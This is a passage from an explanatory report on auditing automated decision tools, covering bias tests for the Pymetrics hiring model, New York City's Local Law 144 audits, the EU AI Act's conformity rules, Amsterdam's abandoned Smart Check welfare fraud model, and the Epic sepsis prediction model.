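The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. In one of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a gap of half a percentage point, breaks the rule, but one that hires 90% and 73%, a gap of 17 points, meets it.

They worry more about incentives. Developers who need to pass a test may remove features and rebuild the model until it passes, without finding out why the groups scored differently. They could also choose test data that helps the model pass, for instance by adding well-qualified people from the lower-scoring group. There is no evidence that Pymetrics did this, and it selected its bias sets largely at random. But a vendor that builds the model, chooses the test data and announces the result could skew the data without a client noticing.

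A model that recommends people at random also passes the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of selection rates doesn't measure whether the recommendations are any good. Pymetrics guarded against this by also requiring a minimum accuracy. Raghavan and Kim want developers to report accuracy separately for each group as well, and to check whether people with the same score do equally well whatever their group. They would keep the ratio as one test among several because it can reveal bias that accuracy measures miss. For example, if a firm's managers have always underrated its Black employees, a model that copies their ratings will look accurate.

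These extra tests would be hard to run on Pymetrics models. A client might supply 80 employees as examples, of whom perhaps eight are Black, far too few to measure a model's accuracy for that group. Some clients won't disclose their employees' race. Once the model is in use, there are plenty of applicants, but the employer never learns how the rejected ones would have performed.

Bana's advice to employers would help with this. She told Smith that they should ideally let a random selection of applicants past screening and see how they do. For an average position, about 1,000 applicants get no recommendation, so admitting 5% of them would give recruiters about 50 more people to assess. If those people did as well at interview as the recommended ones, the employer would have good reason to doubt the model, whatever its impact ratio. Fifty people would still be too few to compare racial groups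 reliably, so a large employer would have to repeat this over several rounds of hiring for the same job.

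## Audits required by law in New York City and the European Union

Pymetrics chose its own pass mark and paid for its own outside audit. Two laws leave vendors and employers less choice. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish a bias audit of certain hiring tools, but lets them use the tool regardless of the result. The European Union's AI Act will bar companies from selling a high-risk system until they have established that it meets legal requirements, but in most cases they can assess it themselves.

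### Which hiring tools the New York law covers

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies when an employer or employment agency uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or choose people for promotion in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

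Software meets the definition if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count under the city's rules: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or from other evidence.

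Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two banks buy the same model. One interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other shows recruiters the score beside the CV and a writing test, and tells them to weigh all three equally. This bank can say it doesn't need an audit, and if its recruiters mostly follow the score anyway, an outsider would have trouble proving it.

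### What the auditor calculates

The auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that it selects. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. The law doesn't require tests of accuracy or robustness, or of how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

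The median is an odd choice, since few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job. Both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher:

| Who advances | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the median | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
| The 200 highest scores | 122 | 78 | 0.64 |

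An employer that interviews only the top 200 could truthfully publish the 0.82.

Auditors normally use historical data, which are records of real candidates the tool has assessed. They may pool records from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Pooling can also hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did for Pymetrics. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, auditors may use test data, which the rules define as any data that isn't historical.

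*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of published audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the type of data was unclear in the rest. In at least one case, the auditor generated the test applicants' scores at random. With enough invented applicants, this gives every group a ratio close to 1 whatever the real tool does, so the data was useless for auditing the tool.

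Under Local Law 144, no audit result bars an employer from using a tool. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, though the ratio may be useful evidence for a rejected applicant who sues under other discrimination laws.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They checked 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

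It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. But an employer without a visible audit may be in any of several positions:

- It doesn't use a covered tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided that publishing it is too risky.
- It has posted the audit somewhere that few people would look.

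An employer may also send notices to candidates by email or post, so one that hasn't published a notice may still be complying. Outsiders can't tell which of these employers are complying and which aren't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but not how many were required to. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had avoided using its tools for New York jobs in order to comply.

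Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. (The study gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but these counts make it nearly 98%.) Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results kept them private. In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, but the reason isn't public.

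Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad audit results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. If employers with good results are more likely to publish them, the published audits will make the tools look better than they are. Suppose that 2,000 employers use covered tools and half of the tools violate the four-fifths rule. If 20% of employers with good results publish them and 2% of the others do, readers will see 200 good audits and 20 bad ones, and might conclude that 91% of tools satisfy the rule when only half do.

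### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Most of the difference from the earlier study may come from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across audits, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

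The bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most of them. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all x applicants with missing information belonged to it:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x).

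Suppose that 500 of 1,000 white applicants advance, along with 180 of 400 Black applicants. The rates are 50% and 45%, so the published ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants haven't stated their race. If all 100 are Black and none advance, the rate for Black applicants is 180 / 500 = 36%, and the ratio is 0.72. If they all advance instead, the rate is 56%, which is higher than the white rate.

Under these extreme assumptions, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. If the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure would be 28%. Auditors could easily narrow the range, because the tool's records show whether people of unknown race advanced. If 50 of the 100 advanced, at most 50 rejected applicants could be missing from the Black group. With the white rate held at 50%, the lowest possible ratio would be 0.80.

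Many audits also leave out basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of them, or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%, although the law requires that date. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. The rules require auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, which can't produce a ratio above 1, so these auditors must have used a different comparison group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and it apparently never published a failing result.

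### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints, whereas a bank examiner can ask for a lender's tests at any time. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

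The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about data and about auditors' independence. All 32 had published audits and came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore covered only companies that had at least tried to comply, and provided no evidence about those that had published no audit.

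Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a seller of these audits, describe the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The department correctly said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is not very reassuring because the law makes such evidence hard to get and the department had decided not to look for it.

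Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

### What the EU will require before release

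The AI Act places its main duties on the provider, which for a hiring tool is usually the vendor. It also applies to providers outside the EU that put systems on the EU market (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An annex lists the high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

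Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Articles 10, 14 and 15 contain most of the requirements that an audit toolkit could help with:

| Subject | What the provider must show |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The level is appropriate to the system's purpose, and the instructions for use state the metrics and results |
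| Robustness | The system copes as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies, and performs consistently over its lifetime |
| Data | Training and test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider has looked for harmful bias |
| Human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and override or stop it |

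The rule on data goes further than anything in Local Law 144 because it requires the data's statistical properties to suit the people on whom the customer will use the system. An assessor applying this rule to Pymetrics could have asked whether the past players in the bias set resembled the applicants for a particular job. The Northeastern auditors couldn't establish whether they did.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also helps with missing demographic data. It lets providers use sensitive information such as race or health to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. Providers must restrict access to this information and delete it afterwards. Applicants can still decline to state their race, so an EU audit could have the same gaps as one in New York.

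### Who decides whether a system passes

Among the high-risk uses it lists, the European Union currently provides for assessment by outside bodies only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Providers of hiring, credit and benefits models assess their own models against the EU's standard. Medical devices follow the procedure in their own product law, which often involves an outside body. New York City requires an independent auditor but sets no standard.

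A provider can also decide that a listed system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. Unlike an employer in New York, the provider must then document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see the assessment.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act itself sets no minimum accuracy or impact ratio. Suppose a vendor requires its hiring model to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women, and the model gets 0.76. An employer in New York could publish this figure and still use the model, but a vendor in the EU would have failed its own test and should improve the model before declaring that it conforms.

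If the vendor had chosen a threshold of 0.75, the same model would have passed. An authority that inspected it later could decide that 0.75 wasn't appropriate and order the vendor to fix or withdraw the model. A system can therefore fail before release, by missing the provider's threshold, or afterwards, if an authority rejects the threshold or the evidence. Official technical standards may narrow the provider's choice of threshold, because the law presumes that a system that follows them meets the requirements they cover.

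Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's lack of fairness metrics leaves companies unsure of their liability and will deter investment. They worked from the 2021 proposal, but the final Act doesn't specify a fairness metric either. They want companies to publish standard metrics from yearly self-audits. Such a standard could easily contain errors, as their own list of metrics does. It defines equalised odds as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates, but these two rates always add up to 1, so the second condition is redundant. The usual definition compares true positive and false positive rates.

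### The dates that now apply

None of these providers needs a conformity assessment under the Act yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the 2027 date covers employment.

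A vendor that puts a hiring model on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change the design. This prevents employers from suddenly losing products they already use, but it also gives vendors a reason to release models early and avoid significant redesigns, even if a redesign would reduce a disparity.

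### Disclosure or a pass mark

The best argument for requiring disclosure without a pass mark is that nobody knows where to set one. The four-fifths rule is a poor candidate because even random selection can meet it. A fixed limit could also block a model that is fairer than the recruiters it would replace, and no law requires employers to publish those recruiters' impact ratios. Disclosure lets employers, researchers and applicants judge the figures for themselves. Without the 116 published audits, for example, outsiders would know much less about how often demographic data are missing.

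Applicants, however, get little from the New York City law. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits turned out to be audits. An applicant who finds a bad result can decide not to apply. DLA Piper describes a right to opt out by requesting another selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, as for some disabilities.

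Requiring a model to pass an assessment before deployment, as the EU does, protects people who never read an audit. It also puts the work on the company that has the model and its training data. Employers in New York usually lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have full access to the model or its training data. But a provider that assesses itself has an incentive to choose a threshold it can meet, and a model can pass on test data and still do badly on real applicants. Such requirements also take time to put in place. New York will have required audits for more than four years when the EU's rules for hiring models are due to apply.

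Gerchick and colleagues recommend a design between the two. Employers would have to register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency would publish all the audits in one place. Employers could still use a tool with a low impact ratio, but could no longer hide the result. They could also still decide that the law doesn't apply to them, but a city could borrow the EU's rule and require them to register that decision and their reasons. The city could then at least count the employers that use these tools, which nobody could do in New York during the law's first two years.

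## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Before any of the AI Act's rules for such systems applied, Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city audited the model for bias, corrected it, audited it again, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. Public bodies seldom leave a record this complete. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little empirical evidence on how public-sector systems behave in use.

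Most of the figures come from journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that requested the model's code and documents in January 2023. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the newsroom knows of. The journalists had to trust the totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. City staff couldn't recreate the original split between training and test cases, and some results differ from the city's own bias report by more than rounding would explain, so the percentages are approximate.

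### The model and the cases it learned from

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city mainly hoped to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

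Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

Here p is the risk score, b is a starting value, and each f is a curve that the training algorithm fits to one of the 15 features. Some versions also add terms for pairs of features. Suppose the starting value is −0.4, an applicant's assets add 0.5, her earlier benefits subtract 0.2, the number of addresses on file for her adds 0.4, and the other features add nothing. The sum is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged applications above 0.56, so it would flag hers. If her addresses had added only 0.3, her score would have been 0.55 and Smart Check would not have flagged her application.

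An investigator can read these contributions directly from the model, without estimating them using a method such as SHAP. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, though other features could still be proxies for them.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its analysis, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. The model had therefore learned to tell good applications from bad ones among people whom a caseworker already suspected. The training data included almost no ordinary applicants, though they would be most of the applicants the model assessed. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been quicker to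 find fault with one group, the model would learn to do the same.

### Choosing which errors to equalise

Lighthouse Reports gives four rates for the city's original model. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that was not worth investigating, and the other counts follow from that:

| Per 1,000 people | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
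| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Worth investigating but not flagged | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly not flagged | 393 | 226 |
| **Rate** | | |
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share (of everyone) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (of those not worth investigating) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (of those flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model's false positive share is 29% higher for non-Dutch people than for Dutch people, and its false positive rate is 70% higher. Its false discovery rate, however, is higher for Dutch people.

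The city chose to equalise false positive share because it wanted every group to bear the burden of unjustified investigations equally. These investigations can be distressing and can delay money that people need. The city rejected false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency that reflects too little of the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its own developers, also describes a practical advantage of the false positive share. The city can calculate it from only the size of each group and the number of people wrongly flagged in it. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people had nothing wrong with their applications, and nobody investigates unflagged people.

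An early question in the handbook's decision tree for choosing a metric is whether developers trust the labels. If they don't, the tree directs them to counterfactual fairness instead of error rates. Counterfactual fairness concerns whether a decision would change if the person belonged to another group. Amsterdam doubted its labels but used an error measure anyway. This may have been the practical choice, since, according to the handbook, experts seldom agree on the causal assumptions behind counterfactual fairness. But it means that a "false positive" in this case is a flag that a staff member judged to be wrong.

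Equal false positive shares don't guarantee equal treatment of honest applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 140 of every 1,000 people in each group in the table, both groups would have a false positive share of 14%. But the false positive rate would be 26% for Dutch people and 35% for non-Dutch people, because fewer of the non-Dutch people in these data had nothing wrong. The difference in rates almost disappears among ordinary applicants. If 3% of one group and 6% of another needed investigating, a false positive share of 7% would mean false positive rates of 7.2% and 7.4%. Lighthouse Reports sometimes writes "rate" where it means "share", which makes little difference for ordinary applicants but a large one for the figures in the table.

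The same example shows that Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict between metrics when it says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The theorem on fairness criteria rules out only certain combinations of exact equality. In the example, the groups have equal selection rates, false positive shares and false discovery rates (35%), although their base rates differ. However, the model misses 56% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating and 45% of the Dutch ones. A city that cared mostly about wrongful investigations might accept that.

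### The first test and the correction

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

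The analysts measured the caseworkers' errors in the same way, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the city knew that its existing process was also biased, in the opposite direction from the model. By the city's measure, the model was worse overall for vulnerable groups, and the team expected the project to be cancelled if they couldn't fix this.

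They used reweighting, which changes how much each training case counts. The usual formula gives each combination of group and label the weight

(expected number of cases if group and label were unrelated) / (actual number).

Take 1,000 invented training cases, 600 from people with a Western nationality and 400 from people with a non-Western one, half of them worth investigating:

| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
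|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 300 | 1.11 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 300 | 0.91 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 230 | 200 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 170 | 200 | 1.18 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western cases and 57.5% of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, both figures were 50%. A feature that helped the model only because it correlated with nationality no longer helps, so training gives it less influence. Amsterdam changed its weights in these directions, though it may have used a different formula.

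Reweighting corrects a mistake if the gap in the labels came from prejudiced caseworkers, but discards information if the gap was real. In both cases, it acts on the labels of past cases and doesn't directly control which new applicants the model will wrongly flag.

By the second test, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and internal testing showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

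But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men apparently remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the original model was biased against full-time parents, and that reweighting increased this bias. The city didn't know because its bias analysis hadn't included whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the corrected model could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The totals the city gave the journalists cover one trait at a time, so they can't show whether he was right.

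### The live pilot

The city then ran a pilot in which it used the model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives April to July.

According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision, so a flag did not lead directly to a refusal. This human review may explain why accounts of the pilot disagree. The Pulitzer Center story says that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both could be right if staff saw the model's label before reviewing the applications, because a comparison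 would have required caseworkers to judge them without it.

The pilot reversed most of the earlier disparities:

| More often wrongly flagged | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, second test | About equal | Men, apparently |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

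The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. It failed at its main purpose because it flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified than theirs.

### Why the second test didn't predict the pilot

The excess of flags has a fairly simple explanation in the threshold. A score from a model that was trained on cases with a high base rate is too high for a population with a low one. If worthwhile cases look alike in both populations, the correction is

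real odds = odds from the score × (odds of a worthwhile case in use / odds in training).

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27. Half of the training cases were worth investigating, compared with 7% of ordinary applications, so the odds for an ordinary application with that score are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, a chance of about 9%. Smart Check would therefore have flagged people with that score even though there was a 91% chance that the flag was wrong. The threshold would have to be 0.93 for an application at the threshold to have an even chance of being worth investigating. These figures are rough because the investigated cases were not a random selection, but they show how misleading a threshold can be when the share of cases worth investigating differs between training and use.

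The first test used recent applications, so it should have revealed this, but it may not have if those applications were an unusual selection. The 30% gap reported for that test matches the table of Dutch and non-Dutch rates, in which about half the people were worth investigating. If the table comes from that test, the city tested the model on a sample much more like its training data than like an ordinary month's applications.

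Lighthouse Reports says that the city could easily have raised the threshold. That would have reduced the number of flags, and the option makes the model's performance look less poor. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications and 33 of those flags (47%) are justified. A model that flags 100 with the same success rate finds 47 cases, 14 more than the caseworkers. If flags on higher-scoring applications are more often justified, raising the threshold until the model flags only 70 would raise its success rate above 47%. The city could have checked this on the pilot data by comparing success rates at different scores.

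A wrong threshold explains the reversal of the disparities less well. It can contribute, because if groups' scores are spread differently, one group can have more wrong flags at a low threshold and another at a high one. But the reversal could also be partly chance. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22% gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 7% of the men (56 people), a share 22% higher for women would be 8.5% (68 people). That difference of 1.5 points has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 4.4 points with a margin of 4.1, and chance would be a less convincing explanation.

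The second test had its own sampling error, and the team seems to have made the problem worse by judging the correction on the same applications that had revealed the bias. Reusing data this way tends to make a correction look better than it is.

The remaining possibility is distribution shift. The applications in the tests were submitted more than a year before those in the pilot, during the second year of the pandemic, when different people may have been applying. A change in the mix of applicants can alter a disparity even if the model treats similar people alike, as in the Pymetrics example. The gap could have reversed if features that raised the score had become more common among Dutch applicants and less common among the others.

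Running the original model on the pilot applications would help separate these explanations. If it was also biased against Dutch applicants, the applicant population had changed. If it was still biased in their favour, the correction had probably gone too far for this population. The comparison would require staff to investigate the applicants whom only the original model flagged, without knowing which model had flagged whom.

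The evidence is strongest for the threshold. Nobody has published the information needed to tell whether chance or shift caused the reversal.

### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports gives the date as autumn 2024 in its overview, apparently by mistake.) He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

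The city doesn't seem to have set a limit for judging whether the bias was enormous. The Pulitzer Center story describes two criteria for the pilot, that the model should be unbiased and that it should beat caseworkers, but gives no numbers for either. If the city had applied the four-fifths rule to false positive shares, the gap between men and women would have passed (1 / 1.22 = 0.82), and the original model's gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people would have failed (13.70 / 17.68 = 0.77). The second criterion gave the alderman a better reason to stop, because the model was supposed to reduce investigations and had increased them.

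Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, the extra time would have added 5,000 to 6,000 applications. In the example with 7% of men wrongly flagged, the margin of error on the gap would have fallen from 2.6 points to about 1.3, just enough to distinguish a real 1.5-point difference from chance. But thousands of people would have gone through a screening the city already had reason to distrust. The city could have avoided this by letting the model score applications without showing anyone the scores, as hospitals do in silent trials.

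Stopping the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, whose errors fell on the same groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The published figures don't show whether the model or the caseworkers were more biased, so it is unclear from them whether applicants were better off without the model. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

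In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink writes that the city can't prevent bias entirely because everybody has it, and he proposes a pilot that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group's applications contain errors, which the caseworkers' records and Smart Check's training data could not. But if 3% of applications have a serious problem, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 and put about 970 blameless people through an inspection.

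The city is less candid in its public record of the project than the alderman was. Its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still states, based on results from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city learned from this spending that the model wasn't ready, which two rounds of bias testing and several outside reviews had not shown.

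### The people who objected to the project itself

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Officials first presented the plan in autumn 2021. The council's comments led them to use fewer features and leave out age, but the council withdrew after six months. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

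*Slimme Check* (2024), published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because council members feared another scandal. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over an earlier scandal, in which the tax authorities, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

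A fairness test could not have answered the council's objection, because a model with equal error rates would still give every applicant a risk score. The proportionality argument is harder to assess, because caseworkers also screen every application for the same few frauds, so a low fraud rate is also an argument against their screening. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, accepted this and said that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The council's position was therefore consistent, but it was as much a criticism of Dutch welfare policy as of the model.

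De Zwart also objected that the city shouldn't use past data to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict. This objection applies less well to Smart Check, which estimated whether an application already contained errors. More relevantly, he asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a model could make just as many mistakes, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

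Officials may find it hard to guess what recipients would accept. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between having humans decide benefit claims slowly and having AI decide them faster but wrongly refuse more of them. Recipients were more sceptical of the AI than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust in it even when paid for accurate guesses. A right to appeal to a human made little difference. The surveys took place in other countries and concerned decisions to grant benefits rather than fraud checks, but they are a good reason to ask recipients directly.

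Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council, then went ahead despite its objections. Elected members of the city council had even less say, since they heard of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The alderman eventually ended the project, as the Participation Council wanted, but did so because the pilot's results were poor. If they had been good, the city would presumably have continued.

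Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has since said that Amsterdam won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Other organisations still disagree about whether governments should profile welfare recipients. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited systems for government ministries, would allow it under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants public bodies to stop using them before the ban takes effect (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*).

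## Hospital prediction models

Amsterdam learned how its model behaved only by using it on people who needed welfare. Hospitals can test a model more safely in a silent trial, in which doctors don't see its scores. Hundreds of US hospitals nevertheless adopted a sepsis warning model that outsiders had not yet properly tested. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it.

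### The Epic sepsis model

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' patient-record software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic released a model in 2018 that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

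In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, published a test on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They measured an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the confusion matrix was:

| | No alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| No sepsis | 29,775 | 6,128 |
| Sepsis | 1,709 | 843 |

The model found 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

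Doctors were also treating most of the 843 patients promptly without the model's help. In only 183 stays, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

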